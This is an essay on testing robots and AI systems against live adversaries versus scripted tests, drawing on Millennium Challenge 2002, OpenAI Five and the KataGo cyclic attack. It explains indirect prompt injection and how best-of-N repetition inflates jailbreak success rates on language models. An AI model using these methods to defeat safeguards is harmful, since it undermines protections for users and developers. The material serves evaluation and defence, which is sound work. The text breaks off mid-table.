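# Testing robots and AI systems against live, unscripted adversaries

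## Scripted tests and tests against people who try to win

Engineers can test the safety of a robot or an AI system by running it through situations they chose in advance, or by letting somebody try to defeat it. Suppose a guard robot must raise an alarm whenever a person comes within ten metres. In a scripted test, staff walk towards it from twelve directions, at three speeds, by day and by night, and the engineers count how many of the 72 approaches set off the alarm. In an adversarial test, the engineers ask a person to touch the robot without setting off the alarm and let her choose how. She may crawl, push a trolley in front of her, wait for heavy rain, or spend a morning watching where the robot points its camera.

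The 72 approaches are a *scripted test*, in which the designers fix the situations and the opposing moves before the test starts. The woman with the trolley is a *live adversary* because she tries to make the system fail and chooses how during the test. If she changes her method after seeing how the robot responds, she is also an *adaptive attacker*. *Free play* is an exercise in which the opposing side may do anything the rules do not forbid, as when US Marines tried to get past a sensor from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The robot is the *system under test*, a term that also covers a vehicle, a language model or any other machine being tested for robustness. Anyone who agreed to take part, including the adversary, is a *participant*. A *bystander* is anyone the test affects who did not agree to take part, such as a cleaner the robot knocks over in the hall or a company whose server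 an attack reaches by mistake.

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer, for example by sending email or running code. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read while doing its task. Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieved the stated goal. The two rates can differ widely. If an attacker makes ten attempts on each of ten tasks and succeeds once on five of them, the rate is 5 per cent by attempts and 50 per cent by tasks.

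A stricter measure for games is *exploitability*, which is how much worse a system does against its most damaging opponent than optimal play guarantees. If optimal play guarantees an average result of *v* and the system averages *b* against that opponent, its exploitability is *v* − *b*. In a card game where optimal play breaks even, a program that loses an average of five chips a hand to its most damaging opponent has an exploitability of five chips a hand.

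### Opposing forces and red teams

Much of the vocabulary of free play is military. In October 1981 the first US Army battalions went to the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, to fight mock battles. Visiting units at first fought one another, as the Army historian Chapman (1992) recounts in *The Origins and Development of the National Training Center, 1976-1984*. From January 1982 they fought a larger, resident opposing force trained in Warsaw Pact tactics. Lasers scored the casualties, and observers collected data for a review after each battle. Colonel John Rosenberger, in *Insights from the National Training Center's Opposing Force, Pt. 1*, wrote that the regiment playing the enemy routinely used technology from the 1960s and 1970s to beat brigades that had the most modern weapons.

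An opposing force of this kind has to fight freely while also helping the unit it fights to learn. The 85th Division, an Army training formation, described its own opposing force as using "creative and adaptive free play" so that the visiting unit could accomplish its training objectives. Somebody has to decide what happens when a win for the opposing force gets in the way of those objectives.

*Red team* is the broader term. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, uses it for surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates and boards of independent advisers. The narrower meaning is the useful one for tests of machines, where a red team is a group appointed to attack a system on behalf of those responsible for it. The board thought the Pentagon's record with such teams was mixed at best. Teams lost their independence,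 tried to work out what the sponsor wanted to hear, or played the enemy as a mirror image of their own side. Its example of a lasting success was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways to find American missile submarines. That team had access to details of the submarines and answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management.

AI developers took up red teams after computer security did. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that the developers did not adopt security teams' practice of agreeing formal rules of engagement before an attack. In a set of 99 papers on AI red teams, none reported a pre-engagement stage, when such rules would normally be settled. The paper also found that none of 69 papers on conventional security teams described an attack on an AI component.

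### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over free play concerns an exercise that the US Joint Forces Command ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, with 13,500 personnel and at a cost of $250 million. It combined live troops with a computer simulation, and its scenario was a conflict in the Gulf in 2007. According to the command's *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for using superior information to win quickly. Blue, the American side, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red, the opposing side, had 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general.

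Van Riper had a grievance from the previous year's game, in which the controllers declared all 21 of his buried missiles destroyed although Blue never knew where they were (Zenko, *Millennium Challenge*, 2015). The command promised him free play this time, and its head, General Buck Kernan, said publicly on the eve of the exercise that the opposing force could win.

Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum whose final point demanded Red's surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever Red did, and struck first. Red launched missiles from shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft while swarms of speedboats full of explosives attacked, overwhelming the fleet's defences. By Zenko's count, the attack sank 19 ships, including the carrier, in about five or ten minutes.

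Kernan needed the fleet back for a real parachute drop and a real amphibious landing, and the live forces were available for only 36 hours, so he told the control team to refloat the virtual ships. The controllers later forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft and made it place its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise.

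If Kernan is right, the sinking proved less than many people believe. In a press briefing that September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he said the live ships had to keep to assigned training lanes off the American coast. The simulation copied their positions, so the virtual fleet sat close to shore when the Navy would have kept it over the horizon. Some of the ships' automatic defences also kept firing at simulated commercial traffic, so the modellers switched them off.

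Van Riper (2002) answered part of this in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*. A flaw in the simulation had stopped Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, so a retired naval officer removed every hit by those missiles from the results. This reduced the losses by one ship, a cruiser. (The Pentagon released part of the document in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) asked for it.) The fleet's position remains a fair objection, and the episode is weak evidence about how a real carrier group would fare.

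Kernan's larger defence was that Millennium Challenge was an experiment, with hypotheses to test in a fixed time, and that Van Riper had treated it as an exercise. This defence holds for some of Millennium Challenge's aims. In one raid, the planners cared more about how fast the Blue commander could turn new intelligence into orders than about whether he won, and a script serves that purpose well enough. Myers (2002), an analyst at the command, also had a point when he wrote in *Millennium Challenge 2002* that new adversaries would not wait while American forces adapted at the pace of the Cold War.

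But officials told the press that all 11 major concepts had been validated. Kernan himself put forward only two of his four primary concepts as ready. In its final report, which Zenko quotes, the command conceded that it had constrained Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted". A battle whose result the controllers have settled can't show whether a concept beats an enemy. War on the Rocks, the online magazine that published Zenko's account, also ran a critique of the command's methods. The critique's first rule of design is never to mix a seminar game, an experiment and a real-world exercise.

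### What the designer decides

A designer who brings in a live adversary still has to decide what the adversary knows, what she may do, how many attempts she gets, what she sees of the results, what she gains by winning, who judges, and when the test stops. Van Riper's report is a useful list of these decisions because he complained about most of them.

Red was supposed to know little about Blue. Technicians cut Van Riper's computer off from Blue's data and put filters on Red's workstations, and he followed events through briefings and a simulated news channel. Even so, Kernan remarked that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", because the live landings had a timetable. The Defense Science Board called the level of access a "control variable", which the test designer can vary. For the guard robot, the adversary could be anyone from a stranger who has never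 seen the machine to an engineer with its source code.

The exercise restricted Red's moves in several ways. Red could not start a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. because the control team lacked the staff to run the simulation around the clock. The controllers rewrote this rule twice in two days, and the last version allowed Blue's land forces, but not Red's, to start a fight at night. Van Riper also asked for permission to use Red's nerve agent if Blue invaded, and the exercise director refused.

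An adversary can adapt only if she gets repeated attempts and feedback on them. A person who gets one try at the robot and never learns whether the alarm went off has to guess, but with a hundred tries and an audible alarm she can search for what works. In 2002, Blue, rather than its adversary, got the second attempt. After the refloating, Bell's staff used what they had learned from the first attack to fend off the later ones.

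Rewards affect how hard adversaries try and which attacks they choose. Van Riper wanted to win because he thought the new concepts were dangerous and expected American troops to rely on them soon in Iraq. An opponent whose pay or promotion depends on satisfying the sponsor has reason to try less hard. Cash prizes avoid that problem, but a contest that pays for every success will attract many copies of the easiest attack.

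The biggest problem in the 2002 exercise was judging. According to Van Riper, the controllers worked out how many ships Blue needed to continue, and so counted only four as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Zenko's account differs slightly, with the fleet sunk and then entirely refloated, but in both versions the people who needed the exercise to continue also decided who had been hit. The lasers at Fort Irwin give controllers much less say over that decision.

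A test can end at the first success, after a set number of attempts, at a deadline, or when somebody is in danger. In the 2002 exercise, the deadline shaped nearly everything else. Kernan said that a real force would have waited or gone elsewhere if Red had contaminated the landing area, but the exercise had no time for either.

Under these limits, Red's commander, Van Riper, had fewer options but still chose what Red would do next. On 29 July, the exercise director began sending operational orders directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper, because Blue had not yet created the conditions for the landings. Red kept its forces and stayed in the simulation, but the people running the exercise now made its decisions.

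The controllers chose which of Red's radars to switch on, so that Blue could find and destroy them and open a corridor for its aircraft. On 5 August, when Blue was too weak to take four disputed islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of the islands surrender. They also scheduled the death of Van Riper's character for 9 August. The guard-robot test would change in the same way if the engineers told the woman with the trolley which route to take and when. A person would still approach the robot, but the engineers would again be testing only situations they had listed in advance.

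### Realism, freedom and harm

Tests that otherwise have little in common can be compared on three quantities. *Realism* is how closely the test conditions match those in which the system will work. *Freedom* is how much the adversary can choose how to attack. *Possible harm* covers injury or damage to participants, bystanders and the machine. None of the three has a unit, and for most tests the best anyone can do is describe them carefully.

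Realism can conflict with the adversary's freedom to act. Live troops gave Millennium Challenge real aircraft, distances and delays. But they were also why Red lost its freedom, because nobody can reset a regiment in moments the way a programmer resets icons on a screen. The live ships also made the simulation less realistic by forcing the virtual fleet close to shore.

The risk of harm limits both scripted tests and tests against live opponents. Some military systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly, according to *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government. The study suggests treating such a system like a newly qualified hospital doctor. The operator first fields the machine's least risky capability under supervision, while the machine records what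 it would have done with the riskier ones. The operator then widens the machine's powers as its record improves. This keeps people fairly safe in realistic surroundings, but it makes the contest less free, because an opponent cannot react to a move that the machine only records.

Testers can also suffer psychological harm. Sinha and colleagues compare people who attack language models to content moderators, whose work exposes them to disturbing material, and recommend that employers limit the exposure and provide recovery services.

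### What scripts do better

Scripted tests are still valuable, largely because testers can repeat them. When asked whether he would allow more free play, Kernan said he would rather run much of this work in simulation, where the staff can stop, reset and redo a trial until they have all the data they need. A failure that occurs in nine runs out of ten needs a different repair from one that occurs once in a thousand, and testers can tell the two apart only by repeating runs under the same conditions.

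Scripts also help isolate causes. Porter and colleagues describe the usual way to design a test in four steps: list the tasks the system will perform, choose measurable outcomes, identify the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick test points that allow conclusions across those conditions. Following these steps, an engineer can test the guard robot in dry weather and then in rain, and measure the effect of the rain. A live adversary who comes in the rain, at night, behind a trolley may well beat the robot, but the engineer can't tell from her success which of the three caused the failure.

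Scripted tests also make versions easier to compare. If last year's robot caught 60 of the 72 scripted approaches and this year's catches 70, the new one is better at those approaches. If a live adversary beat last year's robot but another loses to this year's, the robot may have improved, or the second adversary may have been tired or less skilled. Sinha and colleagues want more realistic attackers, but they also want AI red teams to develop tools for repeatable engagements, partly to make such comparisons easier.

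Scripted tests can also provide proof for a contract or a court. Suppose a safety standard requires the robot to detect an adult who walks towards it in darkness at a stated speed. The maker can produce the dates, settings and results of every such run. Even a week of inventive free play would leave that requirement untested if no adversary happened to walk upright in the dark.

Scripted opponents are also useful in training, for similar reasons. Fight Club International, a wargaming group, recommends a scripted computer opponent when time is short and players are learning tactical routines. Its British arm used one for four of the five missions in a training campaign. Against a human opponent, players focus less on what each soldier and vehicle can do and more on outwitting the other person.

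Scripts work best on machines with few inputs. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), another study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives the example of anti-lock brakes, which act when a simple sensor reading crosses a threshold. A more autonomous machine combines several kinds of sensor data with its memory and its mission, and works out possible actions for itself. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues argue that these combinations are too many and too varied for testers to run even a representative sample, and this is true without an adversary.

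An adversary will look for the combinations the testers left out. Porter and colleagues therefore suggest that testers may have to move from fixed requirements for resisting exploitation to measuring how quickly opponents find new ways to exploit a system and how quickly its makers can counter them.

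## Why a clean record in scripted tests says little about a deliberate opponent

A scripted test measures a machine's average performance across situations that the test's designers chose. An adversary needs only the situation in which the machine does worst, and a machine can do terribly there even if its average is excellent.

### The average and the worst case

Call a situation *x*. For the guard robot, one *x* might be an adult walking from the north, at night, in rain. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the robot fails in that situation, and let *P*(*x*) be the share of test runs that the designers give to it. The scripted failure rate *p* is

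*p* = Σ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*),

where Σ means adding up over all situations. In the test with 72 approaches, each approach has a *P*(*x*) of 1/72 and every other situation has a *P*(*x*) of zero.

Now let *A* be the set of situations that an adversary can bring about, given her knowledge, her equipment and the rules of the test. Once she has found her best method, her success rate is

*w* = max *f*(*x*), for *x* in *A*.

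The second formula does not include the designers' weights, so a situation can be so rare in the script that it barely affects *p* and still determine *w*. Crawling behind a trolley had no weight in the guard-robot script, so staff could repeat the 72 approaches for a year without learning anything about that tactic.

### What a thousand clean runs prove

Suppose the engineers improve the script. They draw 1,000 situations at random from everything they expect the robot to meet, and it copes with all of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of one clean run is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits the record, statisticians usually ask at what *p* a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

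(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*. With 1,000 clean runs, the engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

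Suppose engineers test a robot in 1,000 randomly chosen situations and it never fails. By the rule of three, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Now suppose the robot fails every time in one situation in 100,000 and never in any other. Its failure rate is 0.001 per cent, so the engineers' bound is correct, but the chance that their tests included the bad situation was only about 1 per cent (1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰). An opponent who finds that situation and can bring it about at will wins every time. The engineers would have needed about 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

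Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared random testing with a software adversary in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, and the median of five fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester choosing starting positions at random would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than the humanoid's entire training took, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fall. The adversary was trained on the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of the same humanoid to predict which starting positions were dangerous. Testing those positions produced a fall in a median of 33 episodes. The adversary took six minutes to find a fall, after 70 minutes of training, while random testing took an expected 77 hours.

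The adversary had an advantage because the finished humanoid fell in ways related to the falls of its earlier versions. Unlike a live opponent, however, the adversary could use only starting positions from the ordinary range. In the same study, 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid completed random testing without a fall, so those results could not be used to choose the most reliable version.

### Exploitability

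When an opponent acts and reacts over many moves, the measure of the worst case is exploitability, the *v* − *b* of the earlier card game. In a game between two players where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a policy π is

expl(π) = *V*\* − min *J*(π, σ), with the minimum taken over σ.

A policy gives the probability of every action in every position. *J*(π, σ) is the average payoff to the system under test when it plays policy π and its opponent plays policy σ. The minimum of *J*(π, σ) over σ, written *b* earlier, is the system's average payoff against the most damaging opponent. *V*\*, written *v* earlier, is the value of the game. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for robots that compete physically, and lets both terms depend on the contest's starting position.

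In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a program that plays optimally chooses each move a third of the time and breaks even on average, so *V*\* is 0. A program that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 1. A program that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, loses an average of 0.25 points per round to the same opponent, so its exploitability is 0.25. If the testers' scripted opponent picks moves uniformly at random, all three programs average zero, so their scores don't show which is best or worst.

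The same definition of exploitability applies to a safety test. If the system scores 0 for coping and −1 for failing, and we assume an ideal system would never fail, then *V*\* is 0 and the exploitability equals *w*, the worst-case failure rate.

Even a very strong opponent may fail to reveal how exploitable a program is. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) had a nearly optimal program play a weak one at Leduc poker, a tiny version of the card game. The strong program won only 30 per cent of what the most damaging opponent would have won, because it did not try to punish the weak program's particular mistakes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can also reward brittle programs, which exploit one opponent's quirks but remain open to a counter-attack.

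A computer can work out the most damaging opponent exactly in small games, but not in Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. Timbers and colleagues therefore train an attacker against a frozen copy of the program and measure how much it wins. The result is a lower bound on how much the program can lose, since a better attacker might win more. Wu and colleagues' figures are also lower bounds, because they take the strongest opponent from a finite pool.

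Measured exploitability may also be low because the search for exploits was weak. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a chess program that learned by playing itself, a method called AlphaZero. The attacker learned to beat an early version of the program but not later ones. The researchers suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

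### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can't find the worst situation may still win by trying often. Let *p* now be the chance that one attempt succeeds. All of *k* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p* is 0.5 per cent, a single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance of at least one success is 39 per cent over a hundred attempts and 99.3 per cent over a thousand. A system that blocks 99.5 per cent of attacks is therefore well protected from a person who gets one try, but has hardly any protection from a program that can keep trying for hours.

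Live adversaries learn from their failures, but the formula assumes that they don't and that every attempt has the same chance of success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) further trained an attacker that had never beaten a defended version of the Go program KataGo, and it then won 92 per cent of games. Applied to the attacker's early record, the formula would have predicted no wins in any number of games.

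Targets also differ, which has the opposite effect of lowering the attacker's chance of success. Suppose half of a company's many robots miss an intruder 1 per cent of the time and the other half never miss one. The average is again 0.5 per cent. A burglar who makes 1,000 attempts on one robot chosen at random has a 50 per cent chance of getting past it, well below the formula's 99.3 per cent, because half the time he has picked a robot that never fails. If he moves to a new random robot for each attempt, the formula is right again.

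*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) analyzes the case where the chance that an attack succeeds varies smoothly from one harmful request to the next. The probability that repeated attempts on one request all fail then shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts, much more slowly than the exponential decline under full independence.

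The defender can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets. A burglar caught by the robot usually can't make 999 more attempts, and a website can lock an account after five wrong passwords. An attacker who can copy a language model onto their own computer faces no such limit.

### Reading the result of a live test

If the woman with the trolley reaches the robot without setting off the alarm, she has shown that the weakness exists, but not how common it is or how reliably her method works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept this use of red teams as a kind of "existence proof", a way to find problems nobody had thought of without estimating how often they occur.

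Engineers have to repeat an attack to learn how reliable it is. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on *jailbreaks* (attempts to make a language model comply with a request it should refuse), counts an attack on a request as successful only if all *k* attempts succeed. An attack that works half the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding all ten times. An attacker who needs to get in only once cares about the first figure, but an engineer checking whether a repair worked cares more about how often the attack succeeds on each try, because an unreliable attack can fail once even if the repair did nothing.

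A failed attack proves less than a successful one. Suppose the woman makes ten attempts and the alarm sounds every time. Eypasch and colleagues limit the rule of three to samples larger than 30, but the exact equation (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives an upper bound on *p* of about 26 per cent, so she might still have a one-in-four chance of getting past the robot on her next attempt. That bound holds only for her, and only if her chance stayed the same throughout. It does not cover a more skilful opponent, or the same woman after she has thought about her failures.

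A system can also have a clean record because it avoids the contest. In ten trials by Wu and colleagues, one robot defender committed no safety violations, but it never stopped its human opponent from scoring.

### Comparing tests by effort

Developers often compare attack success rates as if they had all been measured the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison of two methods for jailbreaking Llama 2, an older language model from Meta, with reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The first method collected 392 answers to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one for judging. The second submitted a single answer. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per answer has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers, so the gap between the reported rates is very weak evidence of which method is better.

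Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each harmful request, unaltered, 50 times to a smaller version of the same model, with its randomness turned up. Their judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83 per cent of requests. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, also allowing about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone scored well above most of the other methods, which were below 60 per cent.

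Even with equal numbers of attempts, two systems' results may not be comparable, because the judging can differ. In one of the researchers' examples, two systems each comply with half of all harmful requests, and an automated judge marks 80 per cent of answers correctly for both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system, so it reports an attack success rate of 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other. The goals of the attacks can also differ. In a published set of ten "harmful" requests about political activity, the researchers found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

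To compare systems fairly, testers need to fix what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue, and the conditions they work under. With live adversaries, those conditions include how many hours they have, how skilled they are, how much access they have to the system's internals, and what feedback they get. A robot that lost to 20 per cent of attempts by bored students may be much weaker than one that lost to 40 per cent of attempts by professional burglars who had the wiring diagram.

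Testers can instead report effort, measured as the number of attempts or hours before the first success. When attempts are independent, the average number needed is 1/*p*, or 200 when *p* is 0.5 per cent, so this measure gives the same information as the success rate. When attackers learn, effort is still easy to interpret, while a success rate combines attempts made before and after they improved. A warehouse owner can also compare the measured effort with the effort a burglar might plausibly make. If nobody succeeds, the testers can report that the robot lasted more than 40 hours against five people, which is more informative than a rate of zero.

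The unit for measuring an attacker's effort depends on the attacker. Uesato and colleagues count episodes and minutes, and organisers of contests for people can count hours of expert work. Tseng and colleagues use computing power, and report that retraining their Go attacker took 8 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defence. A defender could not learn this from a win rate.

Effort to first success varies a good deal with luck and talent, so one adversary's time is a poor estimate and testers need several adversaries. It also measures the effort of discovering an attack, which only the first attacker has to make. The woman may need a whole morning to think of the trolley, but anyone she tells can copy her in five minutes.

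### Does a determined attacker overstate the risk?

A sceptical manager could reply that this argument assumes saboteurs. If the only people who cross the yard are staff on their way to lunch, the average is the right measure. With 100 crossings a day and one failure in 100,000, the robot will fail to detect somebody about once every three years. A report that it "fails 100 per cent of the time" against a woman with a trolley would then alarm the owner needlessly.

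Research on games partly supports the manager. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one obscure flaw is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the opponent best able to exploit each one wins every time. The first program is obviously the better player, so they suggest also measuring how hard the flaw is to find. Some flaws also hardly matter outside the test. The attacker they trained learned to beat a strong Go program by exploiting how computer Go counts the score. Human players would have removed the dead stones from the board and given the program the win.

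A tester can also use an adversarial search to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. If she tests wet nights 1,000 times as often as they occur, she can count each failure on a wet night as a thousandth of a failure. Uesato and colleagues did this with their software adversary. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 trials to estimate the ordinary failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence, where random testing needed 510,000. But the tester has to know how often her search picks each situation compared with how often it occurs in ordinary use. She can get this information from a program, but not from a person who improvises a test.

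For most systems, though, the answer depends on who will meet them. Suppose a share *q* of all encounters are with an adversary who already knows the weakness, and the rest are ordinary. The overall failure rate is

(1 − *q*)*p* + *qw*.

With a *p* of one in 100,000 and a *w* of 1, adversaries cause as many failures as everyone else combined when they make up only about one encounter in 100,000. If they make up one in 10,000, they cause ten of every eleven failures. The manager's argument is sound for a machine in a locked yard, where *q* may really be zero, but it is much weaker for an AI agent that reads email from strangers, because anyone can email it, including an adversary.

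*q* can also change after the test. It rises when somebody can make money from a failure, and again when the method becomes public. A company that measured *q* in the first year, before anybody had a reason to attack, would underestimate the risk in the second year. For the guard robot, the objection is weak from the start because the owner bought the machine to catch people who are trying to avoid it.

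## Game-playing systems opened to all challengers

Challengers in a game can try any legal move without hurting anyone, so games show what adversaries can reveal about a system when safety doesn't limit what they try. The two best-documented cases are OpenAI Five, which OpenAI opened to the public for a long weekend in April 2019, and KataGo, a Go program that researchers beat in 2022 with an attacker they had trained for the purpose.

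### OpenAI Five Arena

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. The AI system OpenAI Five learned by playing against current and earlier versions of itself for ten months. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

OpenAI did not take this as proof that the program was robust. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) wrote that a win over champions shows great skill but does not show that a program can cope with everything other players might try. When OpenAI (2019) announced the public games, it said it had known that its earlier program for one-against-one play could be exploited through clever strategies. Five itself had lost a game in August 2018 after a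 live audience picked awkward heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018).

From the evening of 18 April until midnight on 21 April, anybody could play against Five in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. There, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. Twenty-nine teams beat the program a total of 42 times, a loss rate of 0.58 per cent.

However, 3,140 of Five's 7,215 wins were games that the human players abandoned, sometimes straight after the two sides had chosen their heroes. OpenAI counted these as wins because Five never abandons a game, though it accepted that a few people had probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, Five lost 42 of 4,117, or 1.02 per cent. Leaving them out makes Five look weaker than it was, because people mostly abandon games they are losing, but counting them all includes some that ended before play began and so did not test Five. GamesBeat's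 *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins, which leaves out the abandoned games, beside a win rate of 99.4 per cent, which includes them.

Five was close to unbeatable for nearly everyone, but a few teams could expect to beat it now and then, a difference that neither average shows. One team took 10 of the 42 wins. At the average rate of 0.58 per cent, a team would have to play about 1,700 games to expect ten wins. If that team's games lasted the usual 45 minutes, it could have played only about 100 in the 78 hours the Arena was open, even without sleeping, so it must have won at least about one in ten. GamesBeat reported that teams with at least one win won 24 per cent of their games, although leaving out the winless teams inflates that figure.

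It is harder to tell whether those teams had found a weakness or just played well. GamesBeat counted 115 individual winners, most of them holding Immortal, the game's highest rank, which suggests skill. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had teamed up to catalogue Five's weaknesses but that "no one was able to find the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that defeat hand-written game programs. The first human win came in game 459, a little over six hours after the start. If the chance of a human win had been 0.58 per cent in every game, the probability of waiting that long would have been about 7 per cent. This is weak evidence that the challengers improved, or that the better ones arrived later.

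Reports differ on how many people took part. Berner and colleagues thank 39,356 players from 225 countries. OpenAI's tally of 22 April, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), gives 30,937. *Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives "more than 15,000". The lowest figure probably covers only competitive play, since 3,193 full teams would have 15,965 places. The higher two probably include people who joined the 35,466 cooperative games, in which Five's heroes played alongside humans, but that doesn't explain the gap of more than 8,000 between them. The number of competitive players matters most for a test of robustness, and it was probably 16,000 at most. Reports also differ on the number of winning teams, which is 22 in Player.One (2019) and 29 in OpenAI's later paper.

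The challengers' freedom was limited. Five could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI had removed a few items that let one player control several units. Nobody outside the company had a copy of the program to practise against, and OpenAI retired it from competition afterwards. The public's games, including cooperative ones, totalled 10.7 years of playing time, about as much as Five played in one hour of training at its rate of about 250 years per day.

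### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, like Five, learned by playing itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead to improve on the network's initial output. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

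Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run a copy of KataGo on any position, but the attack did not use its network's weights.

The attacker began with random play and repeatedly faced frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers started it against early, weak versions that the KataGo project had published, so that it would have some wins to learn from. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and finally they let KataGo search further ahead.

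The researchers' first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, by inducing KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. They then added a rule restricting when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The new attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

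The new method became known as the cyclic attack. The attacker places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds the ring KataGo has made. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but its network badly misjudges ring-shaped groups. Its estimated chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often drops only one move before the ring is lost.

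The attacker otherwise plays badly, and human amateurs beat it. Those amateurs would have no chance against KataGo, so the three form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues were looking for such a circle because it shows that the attacker wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than by playing better Go.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used its cyclic attack himself without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that someone else ran on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would almost certainly let a professional beat any opponent. Other people then used the attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, four other Go programs. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur can copy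 the attack.

People could also use the same idea against other programs. The human expert beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, a setting at which it plays far beyond normal human ability. Without retraining, the attacking program won only 6.1 per cent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent of 142 against ELF OpenGo, probably because it still predicted KataGo's replies.

### Training against the attack

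KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. It used a slightly different cyclic attack and won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues followed this contest into 2024 and tried two defences of their own. Their main results were:

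| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" attacker | 91% |
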